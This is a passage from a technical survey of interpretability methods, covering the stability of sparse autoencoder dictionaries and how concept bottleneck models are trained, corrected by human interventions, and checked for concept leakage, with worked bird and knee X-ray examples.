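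For images, one option that takes little compute is to name a concept with the phrase that CLIP scores as most similar to it, but this may miss where the concept stops applying. *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) recommends agents that propose a name and then edit images to test it, for instance to see whether a concept follows colour or shape. This takes too much compute for a full SAE dictionary, so *AnyBottle* first selects the few dozen entries that a task needs and builds a CBM from them. It still recommends that a person check the names, because a correctly named concept may be a shortcut. Some entries may also have no ready name, like the chess concepts in AlphaZero.

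### How far to trust a discovered dictionary

**Different runs find different concepts.** In earlier work cited by Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025) in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, changing the random starting weights, dictionary size or sparsity gave a very different sparse autoencoder (SAE) dictionary with a similar reconstruction error.

For example, suppose plain birds have the activation (1, 0) and striped birds have (1, 1). The dictionary (1, 0) and (0, 1) describes them as "bird" and "bird plus stripes", while the dictionary (1, 0) and (1, 1) describes them as "plain bird" and "striped bird". Both rebuild the activations perfectly, but the second needs only one entry per bird, so a penalty on active entries favours it even if the network computes stripes separately.

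Instability makes it hard to claim that a dictionary lists the network's own units of computation, or that a concept missing from the dictionary is missing from the network. But an experiment on a particular entry is still valid. If increasing an entry's coefficient reliably changes the network's answer, that result holds even if a retrained SAE has no such entry.

**Partly random SAEs score well on some tests.** Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs normally and compared them with three restricted versions. One kept every dictionary vector close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. Another fixed the dictionary at random values, and the third fixed the encoder's weights instead. These are the results for one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B:

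| SAE | Variance explained | Detecting a concept with one entry | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained normally | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Dictionary kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Dictionary fixed at random | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The detection test finds the dictionary entry that best separates texts with a property, such as positive sentiment, from texts without it, and measures that entry's accuracy. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing test changes one fact, such as the country Paris is in, and checks that other facts, such as the language people speak there, stay the same. On the naming test, the SAE whose dictionary stayed close to its random starting values scored 0.88, and the normal SAE scored 0.90.

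Some restricted versions nearly match the trained sparse autoencoder (SAE) in naming, detection and editing, but none matches it on every measure. Across three layers in two language models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of variance explained, 21 of 30 for detection and 20 of 30 for editing.

The version that came closest is also less random than it sounds. A vector with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a direction perpendicular to the starting one, which is high in a space with thousands of dimensions. This version's encoder was also free to learn when each entry should be active.

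The results do undermine these scores as proof that an SAE has found the model's real features. In a dictionary of tens of thousands of entries, some will match almost any concept by chance. High explained variance is not proof either. When Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations from 3,200 known features, some common and some rare, three of four SAE designs explained 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. They say they are criticizing how researchers evaluate SAEs, not SAEs themselves, and recommend testing new designs against the same random baselines.

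**Constraining the dictionary may make it more stable.** *Archetypal SAE* (2025) proposes an SAE for vision models in which every dictionary entry must be a weighted average of real activations. In the bird example, this would rule out (0, 1), which is not a weighted average of (1, 0) and (1, 1). The constraint excludes some arbitrary directions, but it can also exclude a concept that never appears alone.

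Rocchi and colleagues compared this design with five others on CUB by testing whether the concepts most active in an SAE matched those most active in a CBM on the same photograph. The archetypal version scored best for two of three networks, but by a small margin, and every score was below 0.14 out of 1. The score measures agreement with human concepts, so a stable dictionary could still score poorly.

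**Concept cones compare discovered concepts with human ones.** Rocchi and colleagues point out that a CBM also learns a set of directions and gives each a score of zero or more. All the vectors that such scores can produce form a cone:

cone(D) = {α₁d₁ + … + αₖdₖ, with every α ≥ 0}

A CBM learns its cone from labels, while an SAE learns one that reconstructs activations from a few dictionary entries. If the SAE has found the human concepts, each of the CBM's directions should be a combination of a few SAE entries. The coverage score measures how much of those directions the SAE's cone can reproduce.

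Coverage alone is misleading, because a random dictionary spreads its entries in all directions. For a vision transformer on ImageNet, coverage was 0.91 for an untrained SAE and only 0.01 for a trained one. But the trained SAE explained 76% of the variation in the CBM's concept values, compared with 20% for the untrained one. On CUB with ResNet-50, the figures were 96% and 85%, so even random features can predict many human concepts there. The CBM is also an imperfect reference, especially if it learned from CUB's species-level labels.

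## Training a concept bottleneck model and correcting its concepts in use

The developers of a concept bottleneck model (CBM) first choose the concepts, then train one unit to predict each of them. Researchers use clustering and sparse autoencoders to find concepts in a network trained without predefined ones, so someone still has to work out what each discovered direction means.

### Two parts and two losses

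A CBM has a concept encoder, g, and a label predictor, f. The encoder turns an input x into k numbers, one per concept, and f predicts the label from these numbers, so the model's prediction is f(g(x)). To build one, Koh and colleagues took an ordinary network, resized one of its layers to k units and added a loss that trains each unit to predict one concept. Their bird model has 112 concept units, followed by a single linear layer as f.

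These k numbers are all that f receives about the input. The design therefore assumes that once the concepts are known, the input holds no further information about the label. Knab and colleagues write this condition as y ⊥ x | c, where x is the input, c is the list of concepts and y is the label.

Each training example needs an input, its concept labels and its final label. The concept loss, L_C, measures how far g(x) is from the concept labels, and the label loss, L_Y, measures how far the model's prediction is from the final label. For yes-or-no concepts and species, both are usually cross-entropy, the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the correct answer. A probability of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.11, and a probability of 0.1 gives a loss of 2.30.

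Koh and colleagues compared three ways of combining these losses:

| Training | Encoder g minimises | Label predictor f minimises |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | L_C(g(x), c) | L_Y(f(c), y), using the true concepts |
| Sequential | L_C(g(x), c), before f starts training | L_Y(f(g(x)), y), using the predicted concepts |
| Joint | L_Y(f(g(x)), y) + λ·L_C(g(x), c), together with f | The same sum |

With independent training, f learns from true concept values but receives g's imperfect predictions when the model is in use, which reduces accuracy somewhat. Independent training helps when a person corrects a concept, because the corrected value resembles those f learned from. It also lets the two parts learn from different amounts of data. In their sparrow study, Bogani and colleagues trained the concept encoder on 28,470 concept labels and the label predictor on only 51 birds. The model distinguished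 two species with 81.4% accuracy.

Sequential training lets f adapt to g's typical mistakes, for example by giving less weight to a concept that g often gets wrong. Joint training also lets the label loss change g. The concept units can then shift towards whatever helps predict the label, which may improve accuracy but can pull them away from the concepts they are named for. The weight λ controls how far they shift. As λ approaches zero, the model becomes an ordinary network, and as λ grows, the result approaches sequential training.

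### Results on birds and knees

Koh and colleagues tested the three versions on the CUB bird photographs and on knee X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The X-ray data cover 4,172 patients in 36,369 observations, each showing one knee at one visit. The label is the Kellgren–Lawrence grade, which radiologists use to rate severity. Koh and colleagues merged its two lowest levels, leaving grades from 0 to 3.

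Radiologists also grade the ten knee concepts, which cover bone spurs at four places around the joint, hardening of the bone at the same four places, and narrowing of the joint space on each side. Koh and colleagues dropped eight rarer signs, such as cysts, because at least 95% of the training X-rays lacked them, leaving the model too few examples to learn from.

| Model | Knee grade error | Knee concept error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
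|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent CBM | 0.435 | 0.529 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential CBM | 0.418 | 0.527 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint CBM | 0.418 | 0.543 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary network | 0.441 | 0.680 | 17.5% | 9.3% |

The knee figures are root mean square errors, which measure the typical size of a mistake, in grades for the label and in standard deviations for the concepts. The ordinary network has no concept units, so its concept errors come from linear classifiers trained afterwards on its activations.

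The bottleneck did not increase the error on the knee task, but it added between 2.4 and 6.8 percentage points on the bird task. Koh and colleagues also trained an ordinary network to predict the concepts as a side task, without making its species prediction depend on them. This network had the lowest bird error, 16.2%, which suggests that the concept labels were useful and that the restriction to 112 concepts caused the extra error. But correcting a concept in this network does not change the species it predicts.

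The concept labels also reduced the number of X-rays needed. A sequential CBM trained on about a quarter of the knee data did about as well as an ordinary network trained on all of it. The birds showed no comparable saving. Koh and colleagues offer a partial explanation from a simplified case in which the concepts and the label are both noisy linear functions of the input. With plenty of data, the independent CBM's avoidable error, relative to the ordinary model's, is at most

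(k/d · σ_Y² + σ_C²) / (σ_Y² + σ_C²)

where d is the number of input dimensions, and σ_Y² and σ_C² are the amounts of noise in the label and the concepts. With 10 concepts, 100 input dimensions, a label noise of 1 and a concept noise of 0.1, the ratio is at most 0.18. If the concept noise is also 1, the limit rises to 0.55. A CBM should therefore save the most data when a few cleanly labelled concepts determine a noisily labelled outcome. This says little directly about deep networks, but knee grading is at least close to it, since radiologists use these same signs to assign the grade.

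### How later training changed the method

One change was to train the model for correction. Some later models replace randomly chosen concept predictions with the true values during training, so that f learns to use them. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, generalises this by adding the term

λ_int · L_Y(f(g(x | c)), y)

where g(x | c) is the encoder's output after every concept has been set to its true value. In a simple CBM this output is just c, so the term is the loss that f minimises in independent training. It makes a difference in models whose bottleneck also carries other information. Several such models gained little or nothing from corrections when trained on 22 CUB concepts, but improved steadily with a large λ_int. For one of them, the extra term added about 10% to the training time.

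The term can replace the concept loss. Espinosa Zarlenga picked 22 units in an ordinary network and trained it with simulated corrections to those units, but without a loss for predicting the concepts. Correcting the units then improved the network's accuracy. The units also learned to track the concepts moderately well, scoring 80.8 on average, where guessing scores 50 and perfect detection scores 100.

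Other methods need fewer concept labels. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes a 2023 method that uses a small set of concept-labelled examples to turn one layer of an already trained network into a bottleneck. Vision-language models can also supply the labels, which makes it more important to know how wrong labels affect a CBM.

Cross-entropy works poorly with wrong labels because its penalty grows without limit as a model becomes more confident in an answer the label contradicts. If an encoder gives "striped chest" a probability of 0.99 and the annotator has wrongly marked it absent, the loss is 4.6, compared with 0.01 for the right label. Training then pushes the encoder away from a correct prediction. *Addressing Concept Mislabeling in Concept Bottleneck Models Through Preference Optimization* (2025) replaces cross-entropy with a loss based on preference optimisation,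 which trains a model to favour one answer over another. In its experiments, even when each training label was flipped at random with probability 0.4, simple CBMs trained with the new loss sometimes beat more complex models trained with cross-entropy.

Random flips are mild errors, however, because they partly cancel out over many photographs. The errors in CUB's species-level labels do not cancel out this way, because every song sparrow photographed from behind has the same wrong label for its hidden chest.

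### Correcting one concept

When a person replaces a predicted concept value and the model recomputes the label, the replacement is called an intervention. Take an invented CBM that uses three concepts to decide whether a bird is a song sparrow:

score = 3 × striped chest − 2 × warm eyebrow + 0.5 × white throat − 1

For one photograph, the encoder predicts 0.2 for the striped chest, 0.3 for the warm eyebrow and 0.8 for the white throat. The score is 0.6 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. The logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), turns this into a probability of 0.35, so the model does not classify the bird as a song sparrow. The birdwatcher can see that the chest is striped and changes that value from 0.2 to 1. The score rises to 3 − 0.6 + 0.4 − 1 = 1.8 and the probability to 0.86.

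Correcting "striped chest" changes a value inside the model and shows how the model uses that concept, whether or not stripes have any causal role in the world. Koh and colleagues give the example of a swollen knee. Swelling may not cause arthritis, but a model can still use it as a clue, and correcting the model's value for swelling can improve the prediction.

Some CBMs pass f the encoder's raw scores instead of probabilities. A person then cannot correct a concept by entering a 1, because a probability of exactly 1 corresponds to an infinite raw score. For their sequential and joint bird models, Koh and colleagues used the 95th percentile of the concept's training scores for "present" and the 5th for "absent". They suspected that this workaround made corrections less effective. Corrections helped more in a joint model that passed probabilities to f, although its species error before any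 corrections was higher, at 22.4% instead of 19.9%.

Koh and colleagues simulated a person correcting the model by replacing its predicted concepts with the dataset's concept labels. Correcting two knee concepts reduced the grade error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they corrected related concepts together, so one answer about wing colour set every wing-colour concept. The gain was large only after several such answers, chosen in random order.

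### Reading an intervention curve

Researchers usually show the effect of corrections as an intervention curve, which plots the model's accuracy or error against the number of corrected concepts. Laguna, Marcinkevičs and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Concept Bottleneck Models*, turned the idea into a single measure called intervenability:

intervenability = average of [L_Y(f(g(x)), y) − L_Y(f(c′), y)]

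Here c′ is the list of concepts after the person's changes, and the average covers the examples and the ways a person might choose corrections. If the bird is a song sparrow, correcting the chest concept reduces the cross-entropy from 1.04 to 0.15, so the photograph contributes about 0.9. A negative average means corrections make the model worse on average.

The left end of the curve shows the model's performance without help, and the right end shows f's performance when every concept is correct. Shin, Jo and colleagues (2023), in *A Closer Look at the Intervention Procedure of Concept Bottleneck Models*, found that correcting every concept cut the species error on CUB to zero. On SkinCon, a set of skin-disease images, about 29% of the answers were wrong even then. The CUB result is largely due to the labels, since each species has a fixed row of concept values that f only needs to look up.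 In artificial data with half of the relevant concepts hidden, the error was still about 13% after all corrections.

The slope of the curve shows how much each correction helps, but a steep curve can mean only that the encoder predicted the concepts poorly before any corrections. Comparing two models by how much each improves would favor the one with the worse encoder, so the comparison should use the whole curves.

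A curve can also go the wrong way. Researchers have found several causes:

- **Too little weight on the concepts.** Koh and colleagues trained a joint knee model with λ = 0.01, and its concept units did not match the true concepts well. Replacing their values with the true ones slightly increased the error. Information about the label can also hide in the concept values, a problem known as concept leakage, and a correction may overwrite it.
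- **Training on predicted concepts.** On SkinCon, corrections raised the error of sequential and joint models whichever concepts Shin and colleagues corrected first. They suspected leakage and a list of concepts that was too short.
- **Hidden body parts.** A common rule sets a concept to 0 when the relevant part of the bird is out of sight. Shin and colleagues applied it to photographs whose concepts the model had all predicted correctly, where corrections should change nothing. The error rose to more than seven times its original value. A black tern with hidden wings still has black wings, and the rule tells f that it does not.
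- **Unusual members of a species.** Most black terns in CUB have black underparts, so the majority vote gives all of them that label. If a person correctly marks a tern's underparts as white, the model may abandon the right species. Shin and colleagues warn that the same thing could happen with people if the concepts included race and the label were a person's occupation.

On both of their tasks, Koh and colleagues found corrections most effective with independent training, and Shin and colleagues confirmed this on CUB. Koh and colleagues also found that replacing the three-layer label predictor in the knee model with a linear one made corrections less effective, although the models had similar errors before any correction. This result is still unexplained.

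### Which concept to correct first

A person who has time to check only a few of 112 concepts needs a good order. Shin and colleagues compared several rules, including the following two:

- **Uncertainty** starts with the concept whose predicted probability is closest to 0.5.
- **Expected change** estimates how far the label probabilities would move if the person answered "present" and if the person answered "absent", and weights the two by how likely each answer is.

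The two rules can select different concepts. In the sparrow example, the uncertainty rule selects the warm eyebrow, whose probability of 0.3 is closest to 0.5. For the other rule, Shin and colleagues measure how far the prediction moves by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities match and grows as they differ. For the chest, "present" would raise the song sparrow's probability to 0.86, a divergence of 0.54, and "absent" would lower it to 0.23, a divergence of 0.04. Since "present" has a probability of 0.2, the expected change is 0.2 × 0.54 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.14. The expected change is only 0.07 for the eyebrow and 0.004 for the throat, so this rule selects the chest.

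On CUB, halving the species error took 43 corrections in random order but 12 when the most uncertain concepts were corrected first. The advantage was smaller when each answer settled a group of related concepts: random order needed 11 of the 28 groups, and uncertainty order needed 7. On SkinCon, ordering by expected change worked best, though its lead over random order was also smaller. Shin and colleagues obtained further gains by sharing a fixed number of corrections across a batch of images, so that difficult images received more.

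The rules also differ in how much computation they need. Expected change runs the label predictor f 2k + 2 times for k concepts, or 226 times for the 112 concepts of CUB. This matters little when f is a small linear layer and the alternative is a few more minutes of an expert's time.

Chauhan, Tiwari and colleagues (2022), in *Interactive Concept Bottleneck Models*, also took account of what each answer costs. A nurse can spot a pacemaker on a chest X-ray, for instance, but other findings need a radiologist. Their method, CooP, gives each unanswered concept the score

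α × uncertainty + β × influence − γ × cost

and requests the concept with the highest score. It then updates the prediction and scores the remaining concepts again. The three weights come from a small set of labelled examples. For one bird photograph, the best fixed order began with the bill shape and wing colour, which were easy to see. CooP requested the colour under the tail, which was in shadow, and the shape of the wings, which were folded.

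CooP beat the fixed order on birds, knees and chest X-rays, but the paper gives the gain from five answers as 5–10% in its abstract and 20–25% in its results section. One weakness of the influence measure is that it averages the label probability over the possible answers before comparing it with the current one, so a large rise and a likelier small fall can cancel out. For the striped chest, the average is 0.2 × 0.86 + 0.8 × 0.23 = 0.36, nearly the same as the current 0.35, although the answer could reverse the prediction. CooP still did better on CUB with both uncertainty and influence than with either alone. A rule with access to the correct labels did much better still, so there is room for improvement.

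### Updating related concepts

In an ordinary CBM, a correction changes only the concept that the person corrects. If she marks a warbler's main colour as yellow, the predicted probability of a yellow crown stays where it was. Vandenhirtz, Laguna and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, addressed this by training the encoder to predict how the concepts vary together as well as how likely each one is. The model treats the raw concept scores as a multivariate normal distribution, with an average μ for each concept and a covariance Σ for each pair. When a person corrects concept i, every other concept j moves to

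new score for j = μ_j + (Σ_ji / Σ_ii) × (corrected score for i − μ_i)

In the sparrow example, the raw scores for the chest and the eyebrow are −1.39 and −0.85, which correspond to probabilities of 0.2 and 0.3. Suppose each has a variance of 1 and their covariance is −0.5, because striped chests and warm eyebrows rarely occur together. The method moves the chest's score as far towards "present" as a 99% confidence region allows, which here is 2.58. The eyebrow's score falls by half as much, to −2.14, and its probability drops from 0.3 to 0.11. With the chest set to 1, the probability of a song sparrow is now 0.90 instead of 0.86. (The full method also draws random samples of the remaining concepts, which this calculation leaves out.)

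Learning the covariances did not hurt accuracy. Before any correction, the stochastic CBM identified 69.9% of the birds, and a comparable CBM with yes-or-no concepts identified 67.7%. An earlier design, which predicts each concept from the ones before it, took 15 times as long to run. The stochastic CBM gained more from the first few corrections than the alternatives did, although the earlier design caught up once nearly all the concepts were corrected.

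The covariances can reflect patterns in the data that a user would not expect. On CUB, the model partly learns which concepts belong to the same species, so one correction may in effect narrow down the species and fill in its other concepts. The same formula also spreads a wrong correction to other concepts. Vandenhirtz and colleagues let users see the covariances and suggest that users could edit them, but they did not test such edits.

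### Making an ordinary network correctable

Laguna and colleagues showed how to correct concepts in a network that has no concept units. Their procedure needs a small set of examples with concept labels and works on the activation z of one layer:

1. Train a classifier, or probe, to predict the concepts from z.
2. When a person supplies the correct concepts c′, search for a new activation z′ that is close to z but from which the probe predicts c′. The search minimises λ·L_C(probe(z′), c′) + distance(z, z′), where λ sets how strictly the probe must agree.
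3. Run the remaining layers on z′ to get the new label.

For a single concept and a linear probe, this moves the activation along the probe's weight vector, much as TCAV moves it along a concept activation vector. As with TCAV, the concept may be decodable from the activation even though the model doesn't use it, in which case moving the activation doesn't change the model's output.

This may have happened with chest X-rays. Laguna and colleagues took a network that predicts whether an X-ray shows any abnormality and tried to correct it with 13 concepts, such as a fracture or fluid in the lungs, but the corrections did not help. They then fine-tuned the layers after z so that the label would be right once the concepts were corrected. After this, corrections improved the predictions more than they did in a CBM. Even without corrections, the fine-tuned network had a 0.81 chance of ranking an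 abnormal X-ray above a normal one, against 0.79 before fine-tuning and 0.77 for the CBM.

On artificial data in which the concepts fully determined the label, CBMs remained easier to correct than the ordinary network without fine-tuning. When the concept list left out relevant concepts, the ordinary network did better. With a complete list, fine-tuning still worked with as little as 0.5% of the original concept-labelled examples. But fine-tuning changes how the network uses the concepts, so a successful correction afterwards does not show whether the original network relied on them.

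### When the correction is wrong

Most of these experiments take corrections from the dataset's labels, so they assume the person correcting the concepts never makes a mistake. Koh and colleagues acknowledged that this makes their bird results optimistic. In their knee data, most concept values came from a single radiologist, while the grades went through a process for settling disagreements.

How much a correction should count depends on who makes it. Suppose the model's probability of 0.3 for a warm eyebrow is accurate, and a person who is right 60% of the time says that the eyebrow is warm. If the person's mistakes are unrelated to the model's, Bayes' rule gives

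0.3 × 0.6 / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 0.39

An ordinary intervention would set the eyebrow concept to 1, cutting the probability of a song sparrow from 0.35 to 0.12. Setting the concept to 0.39 instead would lower that probability only to 0.31. If the person were right 95% of the time, the eyebrow's probability would be 0.89, and setting the concept to 1 would do little harm.

*Deferring Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies learning to defer, in which the model trains on examples of a person's answers as well as the correct ones. It learns when the person is more likely than the model to be right, and requests a correction only in those cases. The experiments cover experts who judge the concepts and experts who judge the label, and both can be inaccurate. The approach needs enough of an expert's past answers to estimate where that expert goes wrong, and a rule fitted to one radiologist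 may not suit another.

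## Detecting and reducing concept leakage

Concept leakage occurs when concept predictions carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. Suppose a bird model must tell apart two equally common species that both have white throats. The concept encoder gives "white throat" a probability of 0.90 for every bird of the first species and 0.99 for every bird of the second. Both predictions are right, but a label predictor with a threshold of 0.95 can use them to name the species correctly every time, even though the species share the concept.

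Leakage makes the explanation misleading, because a birdwatcher would conclude that the model's prediction was based on the white throat. It also makes her corrections unreliable. If she confirms the white throat by setting its value to 1, the model assigns every bird to the second species.

### Leakage in bits

Information theory measures uncertainty by entropy, H(Y) = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y), in units called bits. With two equally common species, H(Y) is 1 bit. The mutual information between two variables is the amount by which knowing one reduces the uncertainty about the other:

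I(Y; A) = H(Y) − H(Y | A)

| What the label predictor receives | First species | Second species | Uncertainty left | Information about the species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True concept | 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Soft prediction | 0.90 | 0.99 | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Rounded (hard) prediction | 1 | 1 | 1 bit | 0 bits |

Espinosa Zarlenga distinguishes two forms of leakage. In the first, shown in the table, the model's prediction ĉ for a concept carries more information about the label y than the concept's true value c does (I(ĉ; y) > I(c; y)). In the second, the prediction for one concept carries more information about another concept than the first concept's true value does. For example, if only the second species has a red crown, the throat score also carries 1 bit of information about the crown.

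### The first demonstrations

In 2021 two groups showed that real models leak. Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, 2021) trained CBMs on the knee X-rays with only one of the ten concepts at a time. Predictors given the concept's true value had errors of 0.59 to 0.80 grades, depending on the concept. Jointly trained CBMs with the same single concept had errors of 0.44 to 0.50, close to the 0.42 they reached with all ten, so the one concept unit encoded much of the model's information about the knee.

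Margeloiu and colleagues also used saliency maps to see which pixels affected each concept prediction on CUB. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the leg, even with independent training. Saliency maps are weak evidence, as they acknowledged, but the patch experiments on CUB described earlier support the same conclusion.

Margeloiu and colleagues attributed leakage to joint training, in which the label loss can reshape the concept units. However, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) reported leakage in an encoder that had never seen the label. The encoder was trained to predict two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5", on images of handwritten digits with every 4 and 5 removed, so both concepts were false for every image. A second network then predicted whether the digit was odd or even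 from the encoder's two probabilities. Without leakage, it should have been right 50% of the time, but it was right 69% of the time.

Soft concept scores can leak class information because a concept probability depends on how far an input lies from the encoder's decision boundary. Two images can both be clearly "not a 4" and still lie at different distances from the boundary, so their scores retain some information about how the data are arranged. *Towards Learning to Explain with Concept Bottleneck Models* (Lockhart, Marchesotti and colleagues, 2022) shows this in a simpler case with four clusters of points on a plane. The concept is which side of a line a point is on, and on each side one class is near the line and the other is farther away. Knowing the concept therefore doesn't help predict the class, but a simple classifier identified the class 86% of the time from the soft scores and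 50% of the time from the rounded ones.

Mahinpei and colleagues also demonstrated leakage between concepts. They drew three independent numbers, and the label was whether at least two of them were positive. A joint CBM that learned only the first two concepts ("the first number is positive" and "the second number is positive") predicted the label with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.999, compared with 0.875 for a network given the two true concepts. AUC is the chance of ranking a positive example above a negative one. Each of the two concept scores predicted the sign of the third number with an AUC of about 0.75, whereas a score that encoded only its own concept would have an AUC of 0.5.

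### Tests of where a concept prediction comes from

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?* (2024) turns the saliency experiment into three tests. Each changes the image outside the region that shows a concept and checks whether the concept prediction changes. If a prediction of "red fruit" changes when only the leaves do, it does not depend on the fruit alone. The first test searches for the most damaging change, the second uses changes that resemble ordinary data, and the third masks part of the image. Sinha and Zhang (2025) report in *A Comprehensive Survey on the Risks and Limitations of Concept-based Models* that, in the masking experiments, CBMs still predicted a concept after the mask had hidden the part that shows it.

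These tests require knowing where each concept appears in the image. A masked image is also unlike anything in the training data, so a model may fail a masking test for reasons that do not affect it in use. The tests also measure where the encoder looks, which is different from leakage. In the throat example, an encoder that looked only at the throat would pass every locality test, but it could still leak the species by giving the first species a lower score because its white is slightly greyer.

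### Measuring leakage

**Irrelevant concepts.** The simplest test repeats the digit experiment on a new design. The analyst trains a CBM on concepts that cannot help with the task and computes

leakage = accuracy of the CBM − accuracy of the best guess

A positive result proves that this kind of encoder can pass on extra information, but it does not measure how much a model with useful concepts leaks.

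**The gap to true concepts.** For useful concepts, the analyst can train a second label predictor, f*, on the true values and compute

gap = accuracy of f(g(x)) − accuracy of f*(c)

In another artificial task, Mahinpei and colleagues found that accuracy was 74.5% with true concepts and 95.9% with predicted ones. Accuracy with predicted concepts fell to 89.5% when they changed only the encoder's last step, so that it output probabilities instead of unbounded scores. The size of the gap therefore depends on details of the encoder as well as on the concepts.

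A model can leak even when the gap is zero or negative, because errors in the concept predictions also lower accuracy. With all ten knee concepts, the joint CBM had an error of 0.42, compared with 0.16 using the true concepts, although the single-concept experiments show that such models leak heavily.

**Conditional information.** Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure only what the predictions add to the true concepts:

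I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

They train one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from the true and predicted concepts together. Each classifier's average cross-entropy, in bits, estimates its entropy term. In the throat example the terms are 1 and 0, so the leakage, which is their difference, is 1 bit. This measure is stricter than comparing I(ĉ; y) with I(c; y), because those two can be equal when a prediction loses part of the concept but adds other information.

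Makonnen and colleagues tested the measure on artificial data in which they controlled how much extra information entered the predicted concepts. The estimates fell as the leakage fell in nearly all settings, and most steadily when both classifiers used XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees. A few estimates were negative, although the true quantity cannot be. A low score may also mean only that the second classifier was too weak to find the leaked information.

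This measure cannot detect leakage on CUB with all 112 concepts. The species-level labels determine the species, so H(y | c) is zero and every model scores zero, regardless of what information its predictions contain. The gap to true concepts has the same problem, since true concepts give a perfect score, which no model can beat.

**Decision trees.** The measures so far give one number for a whole model. Ragkousis and Parbhoo (2024), in *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models*, locate leakage within it:

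1. Train a decision tree to predict the label from the true yes-or-no concepts, with a minimum number of examples in each leaf (the end of a branch).
2. For each leaf, replace the concepts used on the way to it with the encoder's probabilities, and try to split the leaf further with the same minimum size.
3. If a new split separates the classes better, attribute the improvement to leakage. Its size is the information gain, the leaf's entropy minus the weighted average entropy of the two new leaves.

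Suppose a leaf holds 20 birds of each of two species, so its entropy is 1 bit. Splitting it on a concept probability gives two groups, each with 18 birds of one species and 2 of the other. The entropy falls to 0.47 bits, so the leakage is 0.53 bits.

In one CUB tree, the true concepts could not separate the red-bellied woodpecker from the red-headed woodpecker, but a further split on whether the probability of a solid breast pattern was below 70% could. A user can accept this split or stop at the original leaf and take its most common species. However, the method finds only leakage that a tree of this size can use. It also counts splits that fit chance patterns in the training data as leakage, because information gain is never negative.

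### Remedies and their cost

**Independent training** is the simplest remedy. The scores may still contain the extra information, but the label predictor learns only from true values of 0 and 1, so it never learns that 0.90 and 0.99 indicate different species. The resulting model is less accurate. *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) reports accuracies on CUB of 72.8% for the independent model and 82.7% for the best joint model.

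**Making the concept scores uncorrelated**, as concept whitening does during training, does not eliminate leakage. Mahinpei and colleagues applied concept whitening to digits and could still predict each concept from the representation of any other. This is possible because uncorrelated variables can still be dependent. For example, if a score is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, its square is uncorrelated with it but completely determined by it.

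**Hard concepts** remove the graded scores that leaked information in the throat example, because the label predictor receives only zeros and ones. In Havasi and colleagues' version, the model samples 200 sets of yes-or-no concepts from the encoder's probabilities, predicts the label from each set and averages the results.

The usual encoder predicts each concept separately, which causes a problem when the concepts are rounded to 0 or 1 by random draws. If it gives "white throat" and "yellow throat" a probability of 0.5 each, a quarter of the draws will have both colours and another quarter will have neither. Havasi and colleagues therefore use autoregressive prediction, which predicts the concepts in sequence, each from the image and the concepts already drawn. Once the model has drawn "white", it can give "yellow" a probability near zero.

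| Model on CUB | Birds with all 112 concepts right | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Soft, independent | 48.1% | 72.8% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.1) | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint (λ = 0.01) | 0.1% | 82.1% |
| Hard | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, autoregressive | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The autoregressive model came within a point of the best soft model, but took about 4.6 hours to train, against less than an hour for the soft models. In predicting a score that warns of a patient's decline from hospital records, the autoregressive model was slightly more accurate than the joint models (48.5% against 48.0%).

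The concept figures probably overstate the benefit of avoiding leakage. The independent soft model and the plain hard model learn the concepts with the same loss, and they did equally well on the hospital data. On CUB, the hard model trained for 150 passes through the data and the soft model for 60, which may explain much of the difference. With species-level labels, predicting all 112 concepts correctly is also nearly the same task as naming the species.

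**Averaged hard predictions** retain some of the model's uncertainty. Lockhart and colleagues run the encoder many times at prediction time with dropout, which switches off random units, then round each result and average the rounded values. On the digits this brought accuracy down to 50%, as it should be, while averaging the unrounded values still gave 65%. In an artificial task where the concept was ambiguous for one class and clear for the other, the method reached 95%, compared with 52% for plain rounding. Lockhart and colleagues consider this a legitimate use of uncertainty. But the true concept gives no information about the class in that task, so this would count as leakage under the conditional measure of Makonnen and colleagues.

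**A minimality constraint** changes the encoder. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue that the standard training losses don't impose a bottleneck. The concept loss requires each concept score to contain enough information to predict its concept, but nothing stops the score from containing more. In the extreme case, a single score could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

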